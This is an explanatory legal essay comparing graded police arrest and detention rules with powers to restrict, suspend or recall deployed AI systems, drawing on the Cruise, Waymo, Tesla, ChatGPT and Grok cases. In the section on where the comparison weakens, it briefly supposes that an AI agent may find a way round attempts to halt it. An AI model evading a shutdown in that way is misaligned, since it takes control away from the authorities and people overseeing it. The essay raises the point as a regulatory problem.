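# Graded legal powers to restrict or suspend deployed AI systems

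## How arrest powers are graded, and what the comparison with AI requires

Some laws let a public authority restrict, suspend or end the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is already deployed. A graded power matches the measure to the danger, so that a minor fault leads to a minor restriction and only a grave one leads to a shutdown. Few legislatures have written such powers with AI in mind, so authorities have mostly used existing laws. California used vehicle permits against Cruise's driverless taxis in 2023, Italy used privacy law against ChatGPT the same year, and the US government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. The legal scholar Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that the government has neither published the June order nor stated its legal basis.

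Police powers over people suspected of crime seem to offer a model for a more orderly set of powers over AI systems. An officer can warn someone, report them for a summons (a written order to appear in court), arrest them, or hold them in a cell for a number of hours set by statute. Restraint is usually said to rise with the seriousness of the offence. The law of England and Wales is a useful example because Parliament set out the rules hour by hour, and because they show that this description is only partly correct.

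### Arrest in England and Wales

The description fitted fairly well until the end of 2005. Under the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (PACE), police had a general power of summary arrest (arrest without a warrant) for "arrestable offences". These were offences with a sentence fixed by law, such as murder, and those for which a court could imprison a person aged 21 or over with no previous convictions for five years. Parliament also listed some offences that counted whatever their maximum sentence, including taking a car without authority, going equipped for stealing and certain kinds of corruption. For other offences, section 25 let a constable arrest only if one of several "general arrest conditions" held, for instance that the suspect would not give a name for a summons.

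Parliament replaced this scheme with section 110 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*, in force from 1 January 2006. A constable may now arrest without a warrant for any offence at all. The constable normally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person has committed an offence, is committing one or is about to, and must also have reasonable grounds for believing that arrest is necessary for at least one of six reasons:

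- to find out the person's name;
- to find out the person's address;
- to prevent injury, damage to property, public indecency or obstruction of the highway;
- to protect a child or other vulnerable person;
- to allow a prompt and effective investigation;
- to stop the person from disappearing before a prosecution.

The seriousness of the offence is not on the list. In effect, Parliament took the test it had used for minor offences, added investigation and the risk of flight as grounds, and applied it to every offence.

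Because the power is so wide, the main limit on it is the requirement that an arrest be "necessary". The first edition of Code G, the *Code of Practice for the Statutory Power of Arrest by Police Officers* (2006), included the warning that "Arrest must never be used simply because it can be used." Officers were to consider less intrusive means, such as a report for summons, a fixed penalty notice, or street bail, in which a person is released but must attend a police station later, sometimes with conditions such as staying away from a witness. A revised edition, *PACE Code G 2012*, has applied since 12 November 2012 and keeps the instruction to consider less intrusive means.

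Judges take that instruction seriously. In *ALK & Anor v The Chief Constable of Surrey Police* (2025), Mr Justice Bourne ruled in the High Court that Surrey Police had unlawfully arrested a married couple, both Metropolitan Police officers, in 2019. The mother had given their 13-year-old son what she called a light smack on the cheek. Police held each parent for more than seven hours and later told them they would take no further action. According to the law firm Kennedys in *High Court decision restates the law on necessity for an arrest*, the boy was already safe with officers and a social worker, the parents were cooperating, and nobody could say why police had not considered a voluntary interview. But Solicitors Journal's commentary on another arrest case, *Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police v Nugent*, reads the necessity test as requiring officers to consider milder options,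 not to try each one before making an arrest. An AI regulator would want the same latitude, since a rule that forced it to send a warning letter first would be useless against a fast-moving danger.

### The detention clock

The seriousness of the offence matters again once the suspect reaches the police station. Under section 41 of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, police may hold a person without charge for 24 hours, usually counted from arrival at the first station. Each extension requires a more senior decision-maker. Section 42, *Authorisation of continued detention*, covers extension to 36 hours; section 43, *Warrants of further detention*, requires a warrant from a court; and section 44, *Extension of warrants of further detention* (2015), sets a maximum of 96 hours.

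| Hours since the clock started | Who decides | What the decision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 | Custody officer at the station | Grounds to hold the person for evidence or questioning |
| Up to 36 | Superintendent or higher | An indictable offence, a need to hold the person for evidence or questioning, and a diligent investigation |
| Up to 36 more | Magistrates' court, on a sworn application | The same, with the suspect present and entitled to a lawyer |
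| Never past 96 in total | Magistrates' court, on a fresh application | The same again |

An indictable offence is one that a jury can try, which includes ordinary theft as well as murder. In the 1994 text of *Authorisation of continued detention*, a superintendent could extend detention only for a "serious arrestable offence", a narrower category.

Smaller rules help enforce the time limits. An inspector who has taken no direct part in the investigation must review the detention within six hours, and then at least every nine hours. A superintendent cannot extend the detention before the second review or after the 24 hours run out, and must first let the suspect or a solicitor argue against the extension. If police apply to the magistrates after 36 hours when they could reasonably have applied earlier, the court must dismiss the application. If the court refuses an application, police may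 apply again only with new evidence. Police also cannot restart the count simply by releasing a suspect and arresting them again. After a release at the end of the 24 hours, they need a warrant to re-arrest the person for the same offence unless new evidence has turned up or they have made an analysis that they could not reasonably have made before.

Police who skip these steps may have to pay damages. A lower court dismissed two claimants' action for damages against Nottinghamshire's police, but in July 2025 Mr Justice Wall allowed their appeal. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Keeping PACE* (2025), he stressed strict compliance with the duty of regular review.

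All of this happens before anyone has proved anything, because an arrest is a preventive step and not part of the punishment. The reasons for arrest in section 24 concern what the police need to find out or prevent, and the police must release a suspect they cannot charge when the time limit expires, even if the suspect is guilty. Similarly, pausing an AI system during an investigation is not a fine, so an authority can do it on weaker proof than a fine would need. By the same reasoning, the authority has to end the pause once the grounds for it no longer exist.

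### The American contrast

The US Constitution sets no necessity test for arrest. In 1997 a police officer in Lago Vista, Texas, stopped Gail Atwater, who was driving with her two small children, all without seat belts. The offense carried a maximum fine of $50. The officer handcuffed her and took her to the police station, where she spent about an hour in a cell. In *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001) the US Supreme Court upheld the arrest by five votes to four. It held that an officer may arrest someone if there is probable cause (roughly, solid factual grounds) to believe that the person has committed even a very minor crime in the officer's presence.

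The majority admitted that Atwater had suffered a pointless indignity, but it preferred a rule that an officer can apply at the roadside to a case-by-case judgement that a court would review later. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, for the dissenters, would have made a ticket the normal response to a fine-only offence and allowed a full arrest only where the officer could point to specific facts that called for one. Parliament enacted a similar rule four years later. The disagreement applies almost unchanged to AI. An official facing a failing system at night with partial information has good reason to want a simple rule, but stopping a service with millions of users unnecessarily does far more damage than an unnecessary hour in a cell.

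The same Court drew a much finer line on the use of force. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot and killed Edward Garner, a 15-year-old fleeing a burglary, although the officer was reasonably sure that he was unarmed. State law permitted the shot. The Court held that police may use deadly force against a fleeing suspect only where they need it to prevent escape and have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious physical injury to the officer or others. Because deadly force cannot be undone, it required the strongest showing. The seriousness of the burglary was not enough unless the suspect also posed a danger at that moment.

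### Five things a law can grade

The two legal systems between them vary five things. The trigger is the facts that allow an authority to act and the strength of evidence required for them. The measure is what the authority may do, from giving a warning to holding someone in a cell. The other three are the decision-maker, the duration, and the review, which covers who looks at the decision again, how soon, and with what power to undo it.

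English law allows arrest for any offence, so it barely grades the grounds for arrest. It grades the power mostly through officers' rank, time limits and review. American constitutional law also applies nearly the same threshold to all arrests, but it requires stronger justification for more severe measures, with deadly force requiring the most. Since *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), a judge must also normally confirm probable cause within 48 hours of an arrest without a warrant.

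Arrest powers are graded by time at least as much as by seriousness. A constable can act in seconds on modest evidence because the authority to hold the suspect soon expires unless someone more senior and more detached renews it. An AI statute that copied the graded measures without the expiry would lose what makes quick action tolerable.

Perez draws on escalators, process plants and railways rather than police law, and analyses the power to stop a system along four dimensions: what it is technically possible to interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The first three overlap with the measure, decision-maker and trigger in arrest law. The fourth matters more for AI than for arrest, because a constable can assess a street fight unaided but few officials could do the same with a language model. The people best placed to judge a model often work for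 the company that sells it.

The power to stop something can also be given to everyone, regardless of seniority. Anyone may press the red stop button beside an escalator, since the danger is easy to see and stopping is usually safe. But Perez describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, when a man fell and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The accident is an argument for naming an official whose job is to use the power, because a power that everyone has can go unused.

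### How safety regulators stop an activity

An order to close a workplace or a refinery resembles an order against software more closely than an arrest does, because it stops an activity without detaining anyone. Regulators already hold such powers in quite different forms.

Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger of death or serious physical harm cannot shut the site. The inspector tells the workers and the employer about the danger and recommends that the Secretary of Labor go to a federal district court, where a judge decides whether the work must stop. A temporary order made without notice to the employer can last at most five days.

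The Environmental Protection Agency has stronger powers against air pollution. The first step under section 303 of the Clean Air Act is also a lawsuit, which the agency can bring when pollution presents an imminent and substantial endangerment to health, welfare or the environment. But if a lawsuit would come too late to protect them, the head of the agency may issue an emergency order, which takes effect before any court has reviewed it. The order lapses after 60 days unless the agency sues within that time. Suing extends it by 14 days, or longer if the court agrees. As with a suspect held in a police station, the authority must go to court if it wants the restraint to continue.

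The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012 governs sites that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. Member states must prohibit the use of a plant, or any part of one, if the operator's measures for preventing and limiting major accidents are seriously deficient. If the operator has only failed to send in required reports on time, they may prohibit its use but need not. The operator can appeal, and the article that sets out these powers gives no end date for a prohibition.

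Under Seveso, poor precautions are enough to require officials to act, even if no accident has happened or is imminent. This trigger is attractive for AI because an authority that waits for imminent danger may have very little time left to act. But officials would have to judge when an AI developer's precautions are "deficient". Chemical engineers broadly agree on what precautions are adequate at a plant, so inspectors can measure an operator against them. AI developers have much less of an agreed standard, so a copied Seveso rule might leave officials with a duty to act and no firm way of telling when it applied.

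### What an order against AI would act on

"An AI" can mean several things, so an order has to specify which one it covers. The meanings below broadly follow the EU's AI Act of 2024 where it defines a term.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The trained program that produces outputs; one model can sit inside many products | The language model that writes a chatbot's answers |
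| AI system | A model together with the software, tools and interface through which people use it | The ChatGPT website and app |
| AI agent | An AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human supervision | A coding assistant that rewrites a program overnight and tests the result |
| Provider | The firm that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market | OpenAI, for ChatGPT |
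| Deployer | The organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service | A bank that answers customers through a bought-in chatbot |
| Restriction | A measure that limits users, functions, places or capacity and leaves the rest running | An image generator stops making pictures of real people |
| Suspension | A temporary, reversible stop of a whole system or service | A hiring tool goes offline while engineers trace a fault |
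| Withdrawal | An end to the system's supply | The provider may sell the hiring tool to no new customers |
| Recall | Withdrawal, plus taking copies already supplied out of use | Existing customers must switch the hiring tool off as well |

Under the AI Act, "recall" covers disabling a system where it is deployed as well as having it returned. Most software recalls would work by disabling the system.

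How far an order reaches depends on whether it targets a model or a system. Perez explains that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the subjects of the June 2026 order, were the same model. Anthropic released Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, programs that screen requests, which diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. An order against the public system could leave the defenders' version running, while an order against the model would cover both.

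Some of these measures have rough counterparts in police law. Bail with conditions resembles a restriction, and detention resembles a suspension. The main difference is in how they end. A detained suspect goes free by default when the time limit expires, without having to prove anything. After a suspension, an AI provider must usually show that it has met resumption conditions, such as a repair or a new filter, before its system may run normally again. This moves the burden of proof from the authority to the provider. That seems reasonable when the fault is real, but much less so when the authority's suspicion was mistaken and the provider has to prove that no fault exists. Perez finds that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect the reopening stage.

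### Where the comparison weakens

A suspect may resist arrest, but can't carry on in another city while police are holding them. An AI service may run as many copies at once, on servers in several countries and inside products that other firms sell under their own names. For AI agents, Perez identifies the resulting problem as divided control, where a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere and the system may find a way round attempts to halt it. If a provider has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model whatever the provider agrees to do.

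A fault in one driverless car is also some reason to doubt every car that runs the same software, whereas one driver's recklessness gives police no reason to arrest other drivers. One incident therefore supports a broader measure against copies of an AI system than arrest law would allow on the same facts.

Broad measures, however, affect people who have done nothing wrong. Detention mainly affects the suspect and the suspect's family, while suspending a widely used AI system cuts off every user, including some who may depend on it for medical or safety work. The authority has to weigh that harm when it decides whether a milder restriction would be enough. Sometimes a milder restriction is not workable. The June 2026 order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

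Arrest law is also strict because a person's liberty is at stake, whereas the losses from restricting an AI system fall, for now, on its providers, deployers and users. Whether an AI system could itself be the subject of restraint is a separate legal question. The 96-hour limit reflects how long a person may fairly be held without charge and how long detectives need to question them, so there is no particular reason to apply it to AI. Engineers may need weeks to find and repair a fault in a model. The Clean Air Act's 60 days are probably closer to the right length, though Congress did not choose that figure for software either.

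## Cruise robotaxis in California: a reduced fleet, a suspended permit and the rules that followed

California has licensed driverless cars since 2018, so officials could restrict the licences when the cars caused trouble. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver at the wheel, testing with nobody at the wheel, and deployment, which means offering the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission approves commercial passenger service.

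California's licensing of robotaxis is the closest working parallel to graded restraint, because a regulator that licenses an activity can limit its numbers, hours, places or conditions before stopping it altogether. In 2023, though, the DMV's rules provided no intermediate step, and the agency had to improvise one.

### The voluntary cut of August 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 the Commission allowed it to expand to commercial service around the clock. Within days Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at intersections and collided with a fire engine. On 18 August the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet until the department finished investigating and Cruise took corrective action. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to Fox Business' *California DMV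 requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*.

The DMV had to ask Cruise to halve its fleet because it could not order a cut. The rule then in force, reproduced in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, provided only for suspending or revoking a permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the halving as a voluntary step that spared Cruise a more drastic one. Mission Local reported that evening that the DMV reserved the right to suspend or revoke the permits.

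Regulators tend not to use all-or-nothing powers. By the Assembly's count, the DMV had taken formal action against only two driverless-car companies, Cruise and Pony.ai, since it began issuing permits. Pony.ai lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators traced that crash to a rounding error that had shut down the driving software, and the fix affected three vehicles.

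### The crash and the suspension

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over, which is normally the safe thing to do after a collision, and the car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. Smart Cities Dive took the speed from the DMV's review of the video.

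The cap that halved Cruise's fleet made sense as a response to blocked streets, because half as many cars should cause roughly half as many obstructions. But it did nothing to fix a fault that every car had and that a single unusual crash could reveal.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. The two for deployment were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology. The two for testing were that the company's acts or omissions made its testing an unreasonable risk and that the safety of people on the road required an immediate suspension.

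The second ground is about honesty. The DMV told Bloomberg that Cruise had at first withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise said at the time that it had shown officials the whole recording. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. When a company conceals recordings that a regulator depends on, the regulator can no longer judge how dangerous the cars are, so it has good reason to treat concealment alone as grounds for suspension.

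The suspension left Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver in place, so the company could still collect the road evidence it would need to get its other permits back. The DMV set no end date and said it would not reinstate those permits until Cruise had met its requirements "to the department's satisfaction". If Cruise had done nothing, the suspension would have continued indefinitely.

Two days later Cruise paused its driverless service in every other state, although California had no authority there. The suspension was legally temporary, but Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver in California. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, and it now uses the technology in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance feature for private cars. Even a temporary suspension can end a service, because a young company may run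 out of money or backing before it can meet the conditions for resuming.

San Francisco officials had wanted tighter control from the start. The City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) welcomed the suspension and repeated the city's call for the Commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion. Two agencies licensed Cruise, and the Commission had expanded the company's service in the same month that the DMV halved its fleet.

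### The measures in force in December 2026

The DMV published a first draft of new rules in August 2024 and adopted the final version on 28 April 2026, 32 months after it had asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The California DMV may now impose "incremental enforcement measures" where a full suspension or revocation is not required. The adopted text lists four restrictions:

- fewer vehicles per day, in an area or set of conditions that the department chooses;
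- a smaller operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the cars may drive themselves, such as area, road type and weather;
- shorter hours of operation;
- a test driver or support staff in the vehicle.

The list is open-ended, and the California DMV may combine the measures. Its press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), also mentions speed limits.

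The same rules implement Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law that gave police and emergency crews powers of their own. Because a robotaxi has no driver to ticket, the law has police officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. "The manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior", a DMV spokesman said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, the effective date in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

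| Measure | Who acts | Trigger | Effect | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of noncompliance | Police officer | An alleged traffic violation | The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review | No set penalty or follow-up |
| Emergency no-go zone | Local emergency official | An active emergency | The company must direct its fleet out of the area within two minutes | At the time the official sets |
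| Request for information | DMV | An incident, a police notice or a credible public report | The company must answer, and silence is itself a ground for action | When the company answers |
| Restriction | DMV | A rule breach or unreasonable risk, with 30 days' notice; an imminent hazard, at once | One or more of the limits listed above | When the DMV is satisfied that the company has dealt with the fault |
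| Suspension or revocation | DMV | The same grounds as for a restriction | Driverless service stops | The same test as for a restriction |

The lowest step, a notice to the company, is weak. According to the Assembly's paper, a human driver's tickets bring fines and, after enough of them, a suspended licence, while a notice to a robotaxi company has no specified penalty. No number of notices automatically leads to a restriction. After a traffic stop the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the department normally learns of it from the company. A company that hid a notice would be breaking the rules and, if discovered, would risk its permit.

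The no-go zone is the power most like a constable's. A fire chief can impose one in minutes without asking the DMV, and it lapses by itself. It covers one place for a short time, so a mistake does little harm. It addresses a failure the state had already seen in San Francisco. During a blackout there on 20 December 2025, cars run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, once waiting 53 minutes on hold, and the mayor eventually phoned its chief executive.

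At the higher levels, California lists the available measures and leaves the choice to officials. A fully graded scheme would set the strongest measure allowed for each trigger, but here an unreasonable risk can justify anything from shorter operating hours to revocation. The trigger mainly determines how fast the department may act. It must give 30 days' notice for an unreasonable risk but can act immediately on an imminent hazard. The department "may" choose a restriction where a suspension is unnecessary, which is a weaker requirement than the English rule that an arrest must be necessary.

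Review is also weaker than in arrest law. A company that receives 30 days' notice can ask within ten days for a hearing before the measure takes effect. If the measure takes effect immediately, the company has five days to ask, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The measure stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a member of its staff. A robotaxi company can reasonably wait longer for a hearing than a jailed suspect, but having an outside decision-maker might matter to it just as much.

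### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars drove into closed construction zones there and in Arizona. The company stopped its freeway rides and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, but the cars kept running on other roads. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that Waymo called the freeway restriction voluntary. Waymo returned to the freeways in late July, after software updates.

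On 5 November three more Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV found that the company's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates both incidents and reports that the order became public only on 17 November, six days after the DMV issued it.

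The order uses the second measure on the list, a reduction by road type, and applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the department will consider lifting the ban. Service on city streets continues, and Waymo told CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, that it is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel. As of early December 2026, the department had not announced an end to the ban.

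The ban may not be the first use of the new power. A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar events on 18 May. Waymo says it chose to pause in the spring, and it is unclear whether the department had also imposed a formal limit by then.

The spring and autumn measures differ in who decides when they end. In July, Waymo itself announced that its software was ready. In November the decision passed to the DMV, which can ask for evidence and reject it. The DMV might also have accepted the July fix, so its judgement would not necessarily have been better. But a company that loses money every day its cars avoid freeways is badly placed to be the only judge of when they can return.

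The new rules made a partial ban possible, but the DMV might have treated Waymo more gently than Cruise even without them, because nobody was hurt in the November freeway incidents and the department has not accused Waymo of hiding anything. The fault in Waymo's cars also suits a limit by road type better than the fault in Cruise's cars suited a limit on fleet size. City streets have construction zones too, but cars drive more slowly there, so a mistake is less likely to kill a road worker.

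The DMV can also take stronger measures. On another ground, it can immediately suspend any car subject to an open federal recall of its driving software. Soon after the ban, Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over officers directing traffic by hand. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reported that the company was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem. The rule's wording would probably let the DMV suspend every car covered by the freeway recall, on city streets too, but it has not done so.

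### Tesla's Autosteer recall

Under American vehicle law, a "recall" requires the manufacturer to repair a defect, often through a software update, but does not require anyone to take the car out of use in the meantime. It is therefore a much weaker measure than a recall under the EU's AI Act.

In December 2023, two months after the Cruise crash, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because of Autosteer, a feature that keeps a car in its lane while the driver is supposed to watch the road. NHTSA had been investigating crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance since August 2021 and had concluded that Autosteer's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but agreed to the recall. It sent out an over-the-air software update that added alerts and checks on the driver's attention, while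 owners kept driving and Autosteer stayed available.

This approach has major advantages. The remedy reached about two million cars without leaving anyone stranded, and most AI providers could update their services even more easily. Its weakness is that the risk can continue before and after the update. The agency took more than two years to reach its conclusion, and Autosteer stayed in use throughout. In April 2024 the agency opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked, because updated cars had kept crashing.

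California's freeway ban took six days from the first November incident. The DMV could move faster than NHTSA partly because it only had to establish that Waymo's driving posed an imminent hazard, not what was wrong with the software. NHTSA does not license cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and the agency's main power is to find a defect and require a remedy. Tesla's Autosteer also fell outside California's permit scheme because a human driver remained in charge.

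### What a licence adds, and where AI has none

The DMV's four restrictions closely match what a company must declare in its permit application. A deployment permit specifies road types, areas, days and hours, and a maximum speed. A manufacturer must apply for an amendment before it adds a road type or area, changes its hours, or raises its maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour. A restriction removes part of what the department has already approved, so an official can draft one quickly and the company will know what it means.

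Permit holders must also report crashes, immobilised cars and total mileage, and the department can act against a company that fails to answer its questions.

A licence can also require a company to build the tools it would need to obey a partial order before one is issued. Since July 2026, manufacturers of fully driverless passenger cars have had to certify that they can direct their fleets out of an emergency zone within two minutes. By contrast, nobody had required Anthropic to build a way to sort its users by nationality before the June 2026 order.

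Permits had existed for five years when Cruise's cars began blocking streets, yet the law provided no step between a warning and a shutdown. A licence therefore makes graded restrictions easier to impose but does not guarantee them. It is not strictly necessary either, since the Seveso and Clean Air Act powers do not depend on one, but an authority without a licence has to define from scratch which operations may continue, often during the emergency.

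Most general-purpose AI services have no such licence. No US permit sets how many people may use a chatbot, image generator or coding agent, when they may use it, or which tools it can access. Perez notes that Congress has enacted no regime for stopping AI, and that state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but give no power to halt a system. A week before the June directive against Anthropic, the president signed an executive order that recognises the risks of advanced models, but its main section on them expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of their development.

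Some AI is used by licensed organisations such as hospitals, banks and stockbrokers, whose regulators can tell them to stop using a particular system. Such an order applies only to the organisation that receives it, so the same model keeps running for everyone else.

Whether lawmakers should license general AI services is a harder question than the robotaxi case suggests. A car does one thing in places an official can mark on a map, but a chatbot may write poems, diagnose rashes and repair software within an hour, so a permit that listed its approved uses would be out of date almost immediately. Licensing would also slow new entrants, and California took 20 months to turn a first draft into a final rule for a much narrower technology.

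California licenses the conditions in which the cars drive and does not require a new permit for every software update. A similar permit for an AI agent might set how many copies may run, which tools they may use, and when a person must approve an action. The authority would not have to approve each version of the model. An update could still introduce a fault within the approved limits, as it could in a robotaxi, but the authority would already have permit terms it could tighten.

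## ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in Southeast Asia: national blocks lifted on conditions

Chatbots operate without a permit that regulators could suspend, so Italy used data protection law against ChatGPT in 2023, and the service was unavailable there for four weeks. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. All four countries let the chatbots return after their providers accepted conditions.

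### The corrective powers in the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person. Each member state has an authority that enforces it. Article 58(2) of the regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives all of them the same powers. The main ones, from mildest to most severe, are:

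| Power | What the authority does |
|---|---|
| Warning | Tells an organisation that processing it plans is likely to break the rules |
| Reprimand | Formally finds that past processing broke the rules |
| Order to comply | Requires changes, where appropriate in a set manner and by a set date |
| Temporary or definitive limit, including a ban | Stops some or all of the processing, for a time or for good |

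The authority can add a fine to any of these or impose one instead.

Article 58 appears to list its measures from mildest to most severe, but it says little about when an authority may use each one. Apart from reserving warnings for planned processing and reprimands for past processing, it lets an authority begin with the most severe measure. Under the regulation's preamble, a measure should be necessary and proportionate, and those affected should have a chance to respond first. These requirements are close to the English necessity test for arrest, but unlike the English detention rules, Article 58 sets no time limit on a "temporary" measure.

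### The order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and opened an inquiry. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as the company received the order.

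Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four findings behind the order, none of which concerned the leak that had started the inquiry. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT produced false information about people, and OpenAI did not check that users were at least 13.

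Although the order did not mention switching ChatGPT off, the quickest way for OpenAI to comply was to withdraw it from Italy, because a chatbot can't answer people without handling their account details and whatever they type. OpenAI told users that it had "disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy" at the Garante's request, according to Business Standard, and it refunded subscribers. The withdrawal did not address the Garante's other concern, about Italians who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected for training, and the models trained on that data kept running everywhere else.

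The Garante's president issued the order alone, under an urgency rule that he had also used against another chatbot, Replika, that February. The rule, as quoted in the Replika order, requires the full board to ratify such a measure at its next meeting, held within 30 days. The president sits on the board, and nobody outside the authority has to agree. The four-member board ratified the ChatGPT order on 8 April. After that, the order had no fixed end date and was to last until the Garante finished its investigation. The investigation took until November 2024, so without an earlier deal Italy might have gone 19 months without ChatGPT.

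### Nine conditions and the return

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, spoke to the board by video two days later and then asked it to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (its decision of 11 April) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, and the restriction would be on hold from the day it did. They required the company to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used people's data for training, whether or not they used ChatGPT;
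- show users that notice when they registered or first returned;
- let non-users object to the use of their data;
- let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have the data erased;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data;
- let users object to that training;
- ask users their age and exclude minors on the basis of their answers.

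The other two conditions were due after the likely return date. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante, and to submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May.

On 28 April OpenAI reported that it had met the first seven conditions, and Fortune (2023) carried its announcement that ChatGPT was available again in Italy. The April decision took effect on compliance, so no official had to certify anything beforehand. The Garante acknowledged "the steps forward made by OpenAI" (The Decoder, 2023) but kept the power to step in again.

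None of the seven conditions required a better model. OpenAI could meet nearly all of them with web pages, forms and an age check that asked for the user's date of birth, which a child could pass by lying. The company told the Garante that it was still researching how to correct false statements, and in the meantime offered an email address and a form.

If these changes and deadlines were enough to bring ChatGPT back, the Garante could arguably have ordered them while the service kept running. The best argument for the block is how OpenAI handled the two later conditions, a publicity campaign and age verification. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, the decision that fined OpenAI, describes a campaign made up of a newspaper interview with the company's chief technology officer, advertisements in two papers, a web page and a proposed video. The Garante objected on 18 May that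 OpenAI had not agreed any of it in advance, and in June it still thought the revised plan too weak. OpenAI named an outside contractor for age verification on 29 September, the day before the system was due to start.

OpenAI met seven conditions in 17 days while ChatGPT was suspended in Italy, then argued for months over the other two after the suspension was lifted. Those two were also harder to meet, because European regulators had no agreed method of checking ages, so the periods before and after aren't directly comparable. Still, a regulator that lifts a suspension before the provider has met every condition should expect to lose some leverage.

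### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. It found that the company had failed to report the March 2023 leak, trained its models without first establishing a legal basis, informed people poorly, not checked ages and not carried out the campaign. It also ordered a new six-month campaign. In March 2025 a court in Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

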